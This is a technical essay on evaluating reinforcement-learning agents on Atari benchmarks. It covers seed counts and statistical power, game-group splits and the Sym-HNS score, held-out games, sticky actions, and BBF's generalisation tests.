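Five seeds per game was still common on Atari 100k in 2026. *JEDI*, *NASDAQ*, Feigenbaum and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all used five. On other sets of Atari games, *MHWA* used three and *Optimistic Policy Regularization* used only one. Reporting has improved more than the number of seeds. For example, *From Observations to Events* (2026) gives the mean, median, IQM and optimality gap on Atari 100k with stratified bootstrap intervals, as well as performance profiles and probabilities of improvement.

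The first few extra seeds reduce noise the most. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, ran 20 seeds on eight simulated tasks. With two seeds, the 95% interval extended about 90% of the average score on each side of that average. This fell to about 40% with three seeds and 22% with five. On the hardest tasks, it was still about 30% with ten seeds.

How many seeds a paper needs depends on the size of the gain it claims. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, uses a standard formula for this. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain at the usual 5% significance level, it comes to:

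seeds per agent ≈ 15.7 × (standard deviation between seeds / gain)²

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many seeds. With a standard deviation of 0.05, it takes 16 seeds to detect a gain of 0.05, 44 for a gain of 0.03 and 99 for a gain of 0.02.

The three IQMs from *MHWA* have a standard deviation of 0.047, which gives a rough idea of the noise on Atari. With that much noise, it would take about 16 seeds per agent to detect the 0.047 rise in the best IQM between BBF and ITC, and about 56 to detect the 0.025 difference between BBF and EfficientZero. Five seeds per agent would be enough to detect a gain of about 0.08, so the 0.12 lead that Feigenbaum and colleagues report over their BBF baseline is unlikely to be luck. These figures are approximate because they rely on three seeds of one agent, and averaging over 26 games should reduce the noise.

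## Compare groups of games

A method's average score over a benchmark can rise even as it gets worse at a whole class of games. Split analysis reveals such losses by dividing the games into groups and scoring each group separately. Lim and colleagues did this for the 26 games of Atari 100k and found that the baseline agent with the highest mean score was the weakest on the half of the benchmark where agents struggle most.

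### How Lim and colleagues formed the groups

They started from four agents that learn inside world models: IRIS, TWM, DreamerV3 and STORM. Their procedure has two steps:

1. For each game, average the HNS of the four agents.
2. Put the game in the Agent-Optimal group if the average is above 0.75, and in the Human-Optimal group otherwise.

This gave two groups of 13 games. The averages below are new calculations from the raw scores in the paper's appendix, which also lists the number of joystick actions in each game and labels some games as shooters.

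| Agent-Optimal game | Average HNS | Actions | Human-Optimal game | Average HNS | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 6.35 | 18 | Bank Heist (shooter) | 0.59 | 18 |
| Krull | 5.33 | 18 | Demon Attack (shooter) | 0.31 | 6 |
| Crazy Climber | 2.51 | 9 | Hero (shooter) | 0.27 | 18 |
| Gopher | 1.72 | 8 | Battle Zone (shooter) | 0.25 | 18 |
| Road Runner | 1.65 | 18 | Frostbite | 0.22 | 18 |
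| James Bond (shooter) | 1.52 | 18 | Q\*bert | 0.21 | 6 |
| Assault (shooter) | 1.36 | 7 | Ms. Pac-Man | 0.20 | 9 |
| Breakout | 1.25 | 4 | Asterix | 0.09 | 9 |
| Kung Fu Master | 1.03 | 14 | Chopper Command (shooter) | 0.09 | 18 |
| Pong | 1.03 | 6 | Amidar | 0.09 | 10 |
| Kangaroo | 0.85 | 18 | Alien (shooter) | 0.08 | 18 |
| Up N Down | 0.78 | 6 | Private Eye | 0.03 | 18 |
| Freeway | 0.75 | 3 | Seaquest (shooter) | 0.01 | 18 |

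The group names are a little misleading. Kangaroo, Up N Down and Freeway are all classed as Agent-Optimal, but in each game the four agents' average score was below the human reference.

### DIAMOND's lopsided scores

Lim and colleagues then scored two agents that they had not used to form the groups. DIAMOND's world model generates each new frame by diffusion, starting from random noise and removing it step by step. JEDI, their own agent, also uses diffusion, but on a compressed version of the frame with a twelfth as many numbers. Its policy takes that compressed version as input instead of the full image.

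The table gives the mean HNS for each group. The gap is the Agent-Optimal mean divided by the Human-Optimal mean.

| Agent | All 26 games | Agent-Optimal | Human-Optimal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 1.05 | 1.93 | 0.16 | 11.9 |
| TWM | 0.96 | 1.75 | 0.17 | 10.5 |
| DreamerV3 | 1.13 | 2.08 | 0.19 | 11.0 |
| STORM | 1.22 | 2.21 | 0.24 | 9.3 |
| DIAMOND | 1.46 | 2.79 | 0.13 | 22.0 |
| JEDI | 1.36 | 2.43 | 0.30 | 8.2 |

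DIAMOND has the best overall mean and the worst Human-Optimal mean. Lim and colleagues call this a 21-fold gap, though their published scores give a ratio of 22. They name the pattern "performance asymmetry" and argue that the usual summary scores hide it.

JEDI averaged 0.30 on the Human-Optimal games over five seeds, the best of the six agents, and was the only one to pass the human reference in two of those games. However, STORM had a higher IQM on the Human-Optimal games (0.184 against 0.156). On the full benchmark, DIAMOND had a higher mean and a higher IQM than JEDI (0.641 against 0.609), TWM had a higher median (0.505 against 0.361), and STORM had a slightly better optimality gap (0.472 against 0.480). A later paper on the agent, *JEDI*, reports that it matches or exceeds strong baselines on IQM and optimality gap, so these figures apply only to JEDI as Lim and colleagues tested it.

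Two games account for 99% of JEDI's gain over DIAMOND in the Human-Optimal group. JEDI's HNS was 1.23 in Bank Heist, compared with 0.01 for DIAMOND, and 1.04 in Demon Attack, compared with 0.07. On the other 11 games, both agents average 0.14 and STORM averages 0.20. JEDI made real progress on those two games, but the group mean makes this look like a general improvement on hard games.

### Do action counts and shooting explain the gap?

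Lim and colleagues found that Human-Optimal games have more actions than Agent-Optimal games (14.2 on average, against 11.3) and include more shooters (seven, against two). They suggest that DIAMOND struggles with Human-Optimal games because its policy has to learn from full images, which gets much harder when there are many actions and the agent must time its shots.

Recordings of play fit this account. In Bank Heist, DIAMOND and JEDI both learned to move back and forth between maps to rob banks that appear near the exit. The fire button drops dynamite, and DIAMOND kept blowing itself up, whereas JEDI avoided the button. In Demon Attack, DIAMOND stayed in a corner and mostly shot at nothing, while JEDI chased its enemies. But Demon Attack has only six actions, so it supports the part of the explanation about shooting but not the part about action counts.

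Thirteen games per group are too few to establish a cause. If the nine shooter labels were assigned to games at random, a split at least as uneven as seven to two would occur about 10% of the time. Bank Heist is also a doubtful shooter, since the player drops dynamite and doesn't aim. Without it the split is six to two, and random assignment would produce a split at least that uneven about 20% of the time. Games that use all 18 actions split eight to five, and random assignment would produce a split at least that uneven 43% of the time.

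The groups also differ in many ways that Lim and colleagues did not count, such as how far ahead a player must plan. And HNS depends on the human tester, so a game can be placed in the Human-Optimal group because the tester played it unusually well.

The ablations give better evidence about causes because they change one component and keep the rest of the agent the same. Lim and colleagues altered the training signals for JEDI's encoder, the part that compresses each frame, and tested the result on three games from each group. When they added a signal that rewards accurate image reconstruction, the agent did as well as before on the Agent-Optimal games but worse on the Human-Optimal ones. When they cut off the signal from the diffusion model, it did decently on the first group and failed on the second. Splitting the games was useful here because a summary over all six would have blurred the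 difference, though three games per group is a small sample.

### Sym-HNS

Lim and colleagues wanted a summary score that an agent can't raise much by excelling only at the games agents already play well. Their Sym-HNS is the harmonic mean of the two group means:

Sym-HNS = 2 × A × H / (A + H)

A is the mean HNS over the 13 Agent-Optimal games and H is the mean over the 13 Human-Optimal games. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of two numbers. Lim and colleagues did not apply it to the 26 games directly, because a single score of 0 would make the result 0 and negative scores would make it meaningless.

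An imaginary benchmark with one game from each group shows how the formula behaves:

| Agent | Agent-Optimal game | Human-Optimal game | Ordinary mean | Sym-HNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3.0 | 0.1 | 1.55 | 0.19 |
| Y | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| X, with its better score doubled | 6.0 | 0.1 | 3.05 | 0.20 |
| X, with its worse score doubled | 3.0 | 0.2 | 1.60 | 0.38 |

X beats Y on the ordinary mean but scores much lower on Sym-HNS. Doubling X's better score raises its ordinary mean by 1.5 but barely changes its Sym-HNS, while doubling its worse score almost doubles its Sym-HNS.

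Sym-HNS also can't exceed twice H, however high A rises. The six real agents' Agent-Optimal means are at least eight times their Human-Optimal means, so Sym-HNS is close to 2 × H for all of them, ranks them in the same order as H, and adds little information beyond H.

H is an ordinary mean of scores on 13 games, so one or two very high scores can still dominate it, as Bank Heist and Demon Attack do for JEDI. Sym-HNS keeps one group from dominating the other, but it doesn't fix this problem within a group.

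### Swapping two games changes the ranking

Lim and colleagues designed the split, the summary score and one of the agents, so it is worth checking whether small changes to the split would change the result. They took one sensible precaution by leaving DIAMOND and JEDI out of the averages that set the groups.

Freeway is the weak point of the grouping. It entered the Agent-Optimal group with an average HNS of 0.751, just above the cutoff. That figure corresponds to 22.2 points, but the paper's main table of scores gives the four agents 31.1, 24.3, 0 and 0 points in Freeway, an average of 13.9. The two appendix tables apparently use different sets of results for the same agents. With the scores in the main table, Freeway's average HNS is 0.47, lower than Bank Heist's 0.58, so an even split into 13 and 13 would put Bank Heist in the Agent-Optimal group and Freeway in the Human-Optimal group.

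The table shows Sym-HNS for the original groups and after this swap. Both columns are new calculations from the paper's main table.

| Agent | Sym-HNS, original groups | Sym-HNS, Freeway and Bank Heist swapped |
|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| TWM | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| DreamerV3 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| STORM | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| DIAMOND | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| JEDI | 0.53 | 0.40 |

JEDI's score was more than twice DIAMOND's, but after the swap they are almost equal and IRIS comes first. DIAMOND's gap shrinks from 22 to 13, while JEDI's grows from 8 to 11. The swap matters so much because agents tend to do either very well or very badly in Freeway and Bank Heist. In Freeway, DIAMOND scored 33.3 and JEDI 6.3. In Bank Heist, DIAMOND scored 19.7 and JEDI 926.1.

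The claim that JEDI reversed the asymmetry depends heavily on one borderline decision, though this doesn't show that the original groups are wrong. Anyone who uses the split should move the borderline games to the other group and check whether the conclusion holds.

### Why a gap is not yet overfitting

Sorting games by agents' scores and cutting the list in two guarantees a gap for those agents. The four agents behind the split have a combined average HNS of 2.01 in one group and 0.19 in the other, a ratio of almost 11. Other agents tend to score well on the same games, so they will show a gap too. A new agent's ratio is therefore best compared with that of these four, which makes DIAMOND's 22 unusual and JEDI's 8 unremarkable.

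Chance also biases the comparison slightly against the original four agents. Some games joined the Agent-Optimal group partly because those agents had lucky runs, and others missed it because of unlucky ones. A new agent won't have the same luck on the same games, so its gap between the groups will tend to be a little smaller even if it learns no more evenly across games.

Lim and colleagues write that the usual summary scores hide "task overfitting". But the designers of all six agents could have used any of the 26 games during development, so a gap between the two groups isn't a gap between development games and held-out ones. Only tests on held-out games can show whether an agent with uneven scores has overfitted.

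### BBF and EfficientZero on the same split

Lim and colleagues compared only agents with world models that generate imagined play. New calculations from the raw scores that Schwarzer and colleagues published apply the split to BBF, which has no world model, and to EfficientZero, which uses its model to search ahead.

| Measure | BBF | EfficientZero |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-Optimal mean | 3.57 | 2.91 |
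| Human-Optimal mean | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Gap | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Sym-HNS | 1.47 | 1.46 |
| Demon Attack's share of the Human-Optimal total | 60% | 56% |
| Human-Optimal mean without Demon Attack | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Gap without Demon Attack | 9.1 | 6.2 |

BBF and EfficientZero look far more balanced than the six agents above, and their Sym-HNS is almost three times JEDI's, mostly because of Demon Attack, where both have an HNS of more than 7. Without that game, BBF's gap is 9.1, close to those of the four original agents. EfficientZero also depends on Asterix, where its HNS is 3.06. Together, the two games account for 80% of its Human-Optimal total.

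Demon Attack also shows that the "Human-Optimal" label depends on which agents were used to assign it. IRIS, one of the four agents whose scores put the game in that group, slightly beat the human reference on it. If BBF and EfficientZero had been among those agents, Demon Attack would have been one of the most Agent-Optimal games on the list. The label marks games that were hard for a few world-model agents, and it will become less accurate as agents change.

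### Splits that don't depend on the agents' scores

A split is more convincing if someone fixed it before the agents under comparison existed. Researchers have several to choose from.

**Exploration difficulty.** *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) classifies an Atari game as easy to explore if an agent can reach a high score with ε-greedy, a strategy of mostly repeating what works and occasionally pressing a random button, and as hard otherwise. Some easy games allow a "score exploit", in which an agent earns points without pursuing the game's real objective. The paper divides the hard games into those with frequent rewards, such as Ms. Pac-Man, and those with rare ones, such as Private Eye.

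*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reprints the full list, which labels 17 of the 26 games in Atari 100k easy and nine hard: Alien, Amidar, Bank Heist, Freeway, Frostbite, Hero, Ms. Pac-Man, Private Eye and Q\*bert. All of the hard games except Freeway are in Lim and colleagues' Human-Optimal group. The 2016 list also has a category called "human-optimal", but it means games in which agents like DQN reach human level or better, which is nearly the opposite of Lim and colleagues' meaning.

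**Genre.** *AtariBench* sorted its 20 games by hand into shooters, sports, action and maze games, and also labelled each game's main skill, how often it gives rewards and how precise the player's timing must be. Its designers made these labels to test models that process images and text, so they had no reason to favour any reinforcement-learning agent. But only eight of the games are in Atari 100k. Of those, Freeway is the only one with rare rewards and Q\*bert the only maze game, so someone would need to classify the other 18 Atari 100k games before these labels could be used to split the benchmark.

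The ALE sets the number of actions for each game, so it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. Thirteen of the 26 games use all 18 actions.

The next table compares the same four agents on different splits of the games. Each figure is the mean HNS in the first group divided by the mean in the second. The shooter labels come from Lim and colleagues, who chose that property after finding the asymmetry.

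| Split | Games in each group | DIAMOND | JEDI | BBF | EfficientZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Optimal / Human-Optimal | 13 / 13 | 22.0 | 8.2 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Easy / hard exploration | 17 / 9 | 9.0 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 8.7 |
| Other games / shooters | 17 / 9 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Fewer than 18 actions / all 18 | 13 / 13 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.7 |

All four agents do far better when exploration is easy, and by similar margins, with DIAMOND's gap barely larger than EfficientZero's. This points to a shared weakness rather than a flaw in one design. However, DIAMOND has the largest gap between shooters and other games, as Lim and colleagues' explanation predicts.

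DIAMOND's median is 0.08 on games with all 18 actions and 0.82 on the rest, which supports their point about action counts. JEDI's medians differ less, at 0.23 and 0.55. The last row shows a slightly higher mean for DIAMOND on the 18-action games, but Boxing and Krull account for 69% of its total there. Conclusions about groups, like those about the whole benchmark, can depend on the choice of summary score.

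A split fixed years earlier can go out of date. The 2016 labels partly reflect what DQN could do at the time, and Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, argue that stronger agents call for reassessing which games are hard to explore. Which games count as hard also depends on the training budget. DQN's published score in Freeway after long training is 30.8, above the human reference of 29.6, but DreamerV3 and STORM scored zero in the same game at 100,000 steps.

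### When a split does reveal overfitting

Ali Taïga and colleagues used existing groups of games to test exploration bonuses, which are extra rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations. They added several kinds of bonus to the same Rainbow agent and tuned each one only on Montezuma's Revenge, the best-known hard-exploration game. They then ran the agents for 200 million frames on the other hard-exploration games and on the five games that the ALE's designers had set aside for training, four of them easy to explore.

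On Montezuma's Revenge, agents with an exploration bonus reliably reached 2,500 points, and one reached about 5,000, while the ε-greedy agent did poorly. But on five of six hard-exploration games, the bonuses did about as well as ε-greedy, and on Gravitar ε-greedy clearly beat them. The bonus that did best on Montezuma's Revenge did worse than ε-greedy on every training-set game except Seaquest.

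This is much stronger evidence of task overfitting than DIAMOND's gap, because the researchers knew which game they had tuned on and compared gains over a baseline on that game and on new ones. The new games were also of the same kind as the tuning game, so their difficulty alone can't explain why the gains vanished.

The groups can also be separate benchmarks. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, studied agents that add synthetic experience from a learned model to their real experience. The agents controlled simulated bodies using measurements of the body's state, not images. These methods did well on control tasks in OpenAI Gym, but their performance could drop sharply in DeepMind Control Suite, another collection of environments. Testing only on Gym would have missed this weakness.

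### How to choose a split

It is best to choose the split based on what the method is claimed to improve. If the claim is better exploration, the exploration split is needed. If the claim is that the method handles many actions, the action-count split is needed. The claim then implies which group should gain more, so the scores can disprove it.

The researchers should write down the groups before they train the new agent, because there are about 5.2 million ways to divide 26 games into two groups of 13. If they try several splits, they should report all of them.

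They should also check that both groups can show a difference between agents. *AtariBench* keeps a game only if the best model on it beats random play by at least 0.8 standard deviations, among other conditions. On Atari 100k, Private Eye and Seaquest would add little to any group, because nearly every agent scores close to zero in both. Choosing games by category doesn't solve this problem and can still leave categories out. Schmidt and Schmied (2021), in *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow*, ran their ablations on five games, which they describe as two human-optimal games, two with score exploits and one with rare rewards. None is a hard-exploration game with frequent rewards, a category that includes seven of the 26 Atari 100k games.

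Group scores are also noisier than the overall score. If the games vary about equally, the confidence interval for a mean over 13 games is about 40% wider than for a mean over 26, and for nine games it is about 70% wider. Each group score therefore needs its own confidence interval and a check of how it changes without the group's highest-scoring game.

Finally, the comparison should include each group's gain over a baseline as well as its score. BBF's mean HNS is 1.47 higher than SR-SPR's on the 17 games with easy exploration but only 0.04 higher on the nine with hard exploration. On Lim and colleagues' split, its gains are 1.38 and 0.58, although Demon Attack accounts for 77% of the second figure. The exploration split suggests that BBF's larger network and other changes help an agent learn from rewards it finds but do little to help it find them. If so, BBF should also gain little over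 SR-SPR on hard-exploration games outside these 26, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Venture.

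## Test on games and conditions the method was not developed on

The last check is to run the method on games and conditions that were not used to develop it. The ALE was designed for this kind of test, but many later researchers tuned and tested on the same games.

### The ALE's original rule and how it lapsed

Bellemare and colleagues used separate games for training and testing. They used five training games (Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders) to choose the learning rate, exploration rate, discount factor and details of how each method represented the screen. Of the 381 Atari 2600 games listed on Wikipedia in July 2012, 123 had their own page and a single-player mode, ran in the ALE, and were neither prototypes nor adult games. Bellemare and colleagues drew the 50 test games at random from these 123, so nobody could choose test games to suit a method.

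Five years later, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reported that researchers had followed this rule inconsistently. Some chose hyperparameters on the whole suite, and others chose them for each game. The paper recommended going back to separate lists of games for tuning and testing, because a suite of 60 games is small enough for methods to overfit.

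Several well-known Atari papers reported results on games that were also used to develop the method. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced DQN, used the same settings on all seven of its games except Space Invaders. There the agent repeated each action for three frames instead of four, because the blinking lasers were invisible at four. The fix was sensible, but its designers could only have found it by studying a game they also reported on. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), which made agents revisit their most surprising experiences more often, tuned its settings on seven games and, like other DQN papers, reported results on the wider suite. *Never Give Up* (2020), which introduced an agent built for exploration, tried different settings on eight games and kept the combination that beat the human reference in the most of them. It then used those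 settings for all 57 games, including the eight tuning games in the final score.

Atari 100k has no held-out test games, so designers who want them have to look outside the benchmark's 26 games.

Using the same settings for every task only partly guards against overfitting. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, for example, tests the agent Dreamer with fixed hyperparameters on more than 150 tasks in eight domains. This rules out tuning for individual tasks, and settings that work on so many are unlikely to depend on a few. But designers can choose the settings by looking at all the tasks, and then none of them is held out.

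### Sticky actions

The original ALE had a second weakness: its games were deterministic, which rewarded memorisation.

Machado and his co-authors demonstrated this with an algorithm called the Brute. It builds a tree of the action and observation sequences it has tried, follows the best one found so far, and occasionally presses a random button to look for a better one. Under an earlier test procedure, the Brute beat the best learning method of its time on 45 of 55 games.

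Sticky actions break such sequences by delaying some moves. With a 25% chance of repetition at each frame, a new action starts on time in 75% of cases, one frame late in 19% and two frames late in 5%. An agent that watches the screen can adjust to delays this short, but an agent replaying a memorised sequence can't. If the sequence contains 20 changes of action, the chance that all 20 start on time is 0.3%.

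Machado and colleagues trained the Brute and DQN for 50 million frames on the ALE's five training games, with and without sticky actions:

| Game | Brute, no sticky actions | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no sticky actions | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
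| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute outscored DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders without sticky actions. When sticky actions were added, the Brute lost at least 62% of its score in every game, while DQN never lost more than 11%.

Starting each game with a random number of idle moves is a simple way to add randomness, but it has no effect in Freeway, and algorithms like the Brute still do well. Replacing some actions with random ones can do too much damage in games like Q\*bert, where one wrong move sends the player off the edge of a pyramid. With sticky actions, the agent can cancel a dangerous move before the player falls.

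Sticky actions can also help detect task overfitting on Atari 100k, because the standard benchmark leaves them off. A method tuned only on predictable games may depend on that predictability without its designers noticing.

### How BBF did on 29 unseen games

Schwarzer and colleagues developed BBF on the 26 games of Atari 100k and then asked whether they had overfitted them. The ALE suite they used has 55 games, which left 29 that they had not developed it on. They ran four tests:

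| Test | Games | Replay ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one component at a time | 29 unseen | 2 | Every component gave a large improvement |
| Turn on sticky actions | The 26, and all 55 | 8 | No significant change in IQM on either |
| Compare with DQN, which had 500 times as much play | The 26, and the 29 unseen | 8 | BBF roughly matched DQN on each group |
| Train for 1 million steps with sticky actions | All 55 | 2 | BBF stayed ahead of SPR and SR-SPR |

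The first test is an ablation study on held-out games. BBF adds to SR-SPR a wider and deeper network, weight decay (which keeps the network's weights small), and stronger resets, which move the image-processing layers 50% of the way towards random values instead of 20%. BBF also reduces the number of steps of reward the agent sums in each update, from 10 after each reset down to 3. The designers chose all of these additions using the 26 games, so each might help only on those games.

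BBF scored much lower on the 29 unseen games than on the 26 in Atari 100k. This drop alone doesn't show overfitting, because DQN's scores fell by even more, and its designers had never used Atari 100k. Schwarzer and colleagues concluded that the 29 games are harder for agents in general and that they had no evidence of BBF overfitting relative to DQN.

### Comparing gains on the two groups

The reasoning behind that conclusion applies to any method. Suppose that a method's score on a group of games is the sum of three parts:

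score = q + e + t

Here q is the method's general ability, e is how easy the games are, and t is the bonus from having been tuned on them. On held-out games, t is zero. Subtracting a baseline's score from the new method's score removes e, because both played the same games:

gain on development games = (q_new − q_base) + (t_new − t_base)

gain on held-out games = q_new − q_base

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves t_new − t_base, which is the part of the gain that did not carry over. A reviewer can calculate this loss from four summary scores:

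loss = (new − baseline on development games) − (new − baseline on held-out games)

The loss measures how much more the new method was fitted to the development games than the baseline was. It is zero if both were fitted equally, even if both overfitted badly.

The next table applies the calculation to invented IQMs for three methods. In each case the baseline scores 0.60 on the development games and 0.30 on the held-out games.

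| Method | Development games | Held-out games | Gain, development | Gain, held-out | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.27 |

Method A kept its gain on the new games, but method C did not. Method B is harder to judge because half of its gain disappeared, yet it scored 1.5 times as much as the baseline on both groups of games. If harder games reduce every agent's score in proportion, B has not overfitted. The formula instead assumes that difficulty subtracts the same amount from every agent, and nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. When the difference from the baseline and the ratio to it lead to different conclusions, a paper should report both.

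Ablations on held-out games raise the same issue. Schwarzer and colleagues report each component's effect as a percentage of BBF's IQM, and write that the components generally help even more on the 29 unseen games. Whether they help more can depend on the unit. In another invented example, suppose BBF scored 1.0 on the 26 games and 0.4 on the 29, and removing a component lowered those scores by 0.20 and 0.12. The drop would be 20% on the first group and 30% on the second, although the component added fewer points on the second.

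The loss is noisier than a gain because it combines four scores instead of two. If each IQM has a standard deviation of 0.05 between seeds, five seeds per game give the loss a standard error of about 0.045, so a loss much smaller than 0.09 would be hard to distinguish from variation between seeds. Detecting a loss of 0.05 would take about 32 seeds per agent, twice as many as detecting a gain of that size.

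BBF roughly matched DQN on both groups, so the loss in its gain over DQN is close to zero whichever units are used.

### Is DQN a fair baseline?

The comparison with DQN is imperfect because the two agents had different amounts of data and DQN had been tuned on at least one of the two groups of games.

DQN trained for 50 million steps and BBF for 100,000. DQN's published settings make a comparison at equal data almost meaningless. According to *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework that reproduces them, DQN plays 50,000 steps before it starts to learn, which is half of what Atari 100k allows. It then reduces its random play over a million steps, so after 100,000 steps it would still choose about 95% of its actions at random. Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that the best settings often change with the amount of training data.

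The difference in data probably makes the test harder for BBF. The 26 games should be especially easy for BBF, a descendant of Rainbow, because Kaiser and colleagues kept games that Rainbow or SimPLe could start to learn within 100,000 steps. The 29 unseen games also include five of the seven Atari games with the rarest rewards. Even without overfitting, BBF's performance should have dropped more than DQN's, but it did not.

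However, the formula assumes that BBF's general ability is the same on both groups, which may not be true. BBF's larger network and extra training signals might help most in hard games, and that advantage could hide an overfitting loss of about the same size.

DQN's development games matter less because they are split between the two groups. Of the seven in the 2013 paper, Breakout, Pong, Q\*bert and Seaquest are among the 26, and Beam Rider, Enduro and Space Invaders are among the 29. Any fit to those games would raise DQN's scores in both groups, by slightly more in the 26.

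A bigger concern is that BBF's predecessors may already have been fitted to the 26 games before anyone started work on BBF. BBF derives from Rainbow, which uses prioritised replay, and *Prioritized Experience Replay* tuned its settings on seven games that are all among the 26 (Alien, Asterix, Battle Zone, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong and Q\*bert). Two later predecessors, SPR and SR-SPR, were both tested on Atari 100k.

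Two different baselines would separate these possibilities. Comparing BBF with SR-SPR would test only what BBF's designers added, because any fit in the parts both agents share would cancel out. On the 26 games, BBF's IQM is about 0.45 above SR-SPR's at every replay ratio. The comparison also needs the gap on the other 29 games. Schwarzer and colleagues have already trained both agents on all 55, but their published learning curves combine the two groups, so someone would need to split them.

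Testing the whole lineage would require a baseline from outside it. A suitable one would be a simple agent tuned for 100,000 steps, with the same number of trials as BBF, on a few games drawn equally from the 26 and the 29 so that it isn't specially fitted to either group. The games used for tuning could be left out of the comparison.

This test takes modest compute by the standards of the field. A BBF run takes about 10 hours on half of an A100 GPU at a replay ratio of 8, and about a quarter as long at a ratio of 2. Five seeds on the 29 games at the lower ratio would take roughly 180 GPU-hours per agent. Atari-5 would take less compute, but only three of its games are outside the 26.

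The ablations are the strongest evidence that BBF's own changes are general, since they compare versions of one agent with equal data on games not used in its development. The DQN comparison suggests that the parts BBF inherited did not cause a large loss either, though it could miss a moderate one.

### Longer runs

Designers can also test a method with an amount of play it was not tuned for. Schwarzer and colleagues trained BBF, SR-SPR and SPR for a million steps, ten times the usual number, on the 55 games without changing any settings. SPR and SR-SPR stopped improving, and SR-SPR's lead over SPR faded by the end. BBF stayed ahead of both. It passed DQN's final score before 200,000 steps, and by a million steps it matched Rainbow's score after 20 million.

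SR-SPR's lead over SPR on Atari 100k was therefore real, but it was specific to short runs, which limits any claim that SR-SPR learns better in general. Testing on longer runs also takes fairly little compute. At a replay ratio of 2, a million steps take only 2.5 times as much compute as a standard BBF run at a ratio of 8.

### Altered games test the trained agent

Another kind of test changes a game after the agent has learned it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) introduced HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on 33 or more Atari games. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari alters the console's memory while a game runs. Most of the variations make the game easier. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, one variation stops all the cars. In Frostbite, another lines up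 the floating ice blocks and keeps them still.

Researchers took agents that had trained for 200 million frames on the original games, with sticky actions, and ran them on about 30 variations of 17 games without further training. Every type of agent scored significantly worse. In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, and agents had learned the shortcut of using the opponent's position to decide where to go. They therefore played worse when a variation froze the opponent after each of its shots.

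People adapted much better than the agents. In an online study, 128 participants practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a variation for 15 minutes each. The comparison with people makes the result convincing because it shows that the altered games had not simply become harder.

*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt more than 45 Atari games in new code that runs on a GPU. Researchers can edit the rules directly, for example by moving the ladders in Kangaroo, which HackAtari can't do. Agents trained with PPO on 15 unmodified games again generally scored lower on altered versions. The rebuilt games are not exact copies, but most learning curves were similar when the project compared how agents learn in the rebuilt and original games.

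Neither result shows task overfitting. An agent trained on Freeway has overfitted Freeway if it fails when the cars stop, but the method that produced it may still learn dozens of unfamiliar games well. Conversely, a method tuned closely to 26 games could fail to learn a 27th, even if the agents it produces cope with every variation of the 26. Delfosse et al. also distinguish a versatile algorithm from a trained agent that generalises, and their work addresses only the second.

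Researchers can also use the same variations to test a method by training a new agent from scratch on each one. JAXtari makes this practical, since a PPO agent can complete 100 million steps from screen images in under an hour on one GPU. The ALE has also offered alternative game modes and difficulty levels since its 2017 revision. But a variation of Frostbite is still much like Frostbite, so learning it is weaker evidence of generality than learning a game the method's designers never used.

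A game can also be called "held-out" because a trained model has not seen it, even if it was used to develop the method. *MHWA* adapted its multi-game world model to five other games, using 5,000 recorded steps of expert play from each. The results were competitive with an earlier model on Pong and Yars' Revenge but weaker on Robotank. All five games were new to the model, but Pong has been used to develop Atari methods since 2013, so it can't be treated as unseen when evaluating the method.

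### Testing on whole new benchmarks

All of BBF's tests used Atari games, which share a screen format, a joystick and a style of design. A broader claim needs tests in environments that differ in all three. *disco rl* (Oh et al., 2025) describes such a test for an update rule learned by a program rather than written by a person.

An update rule determines how an agent changes after each experience. In most methods, people write it as an equation. Oh and his co-authors replaced the equation with a second neural network. They trained it by running a large population of agents in many environments and adjusting the network so that the agents learned better. They then froze the network and used it to train new agents in other environments.

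The tests had two stages:

1. They learned a first rule, Disco57, on the 57 Atari games. They tested it on ProcGen and on DMLab-30, a set of 30 three-dimensional tasks.
2. They added ProcGen and DMLab-30 to the learning environments and produced a second rule, Disco103. They tested both rules on three more benchmarks: the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the puzzle game Sokoban.

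The learned rules reportedly beat or compete with the best existing methods on several benchmarks, including ones with very different screens and actions from those used to learn the rules. Performance also improved as the number and variety of environments increased.

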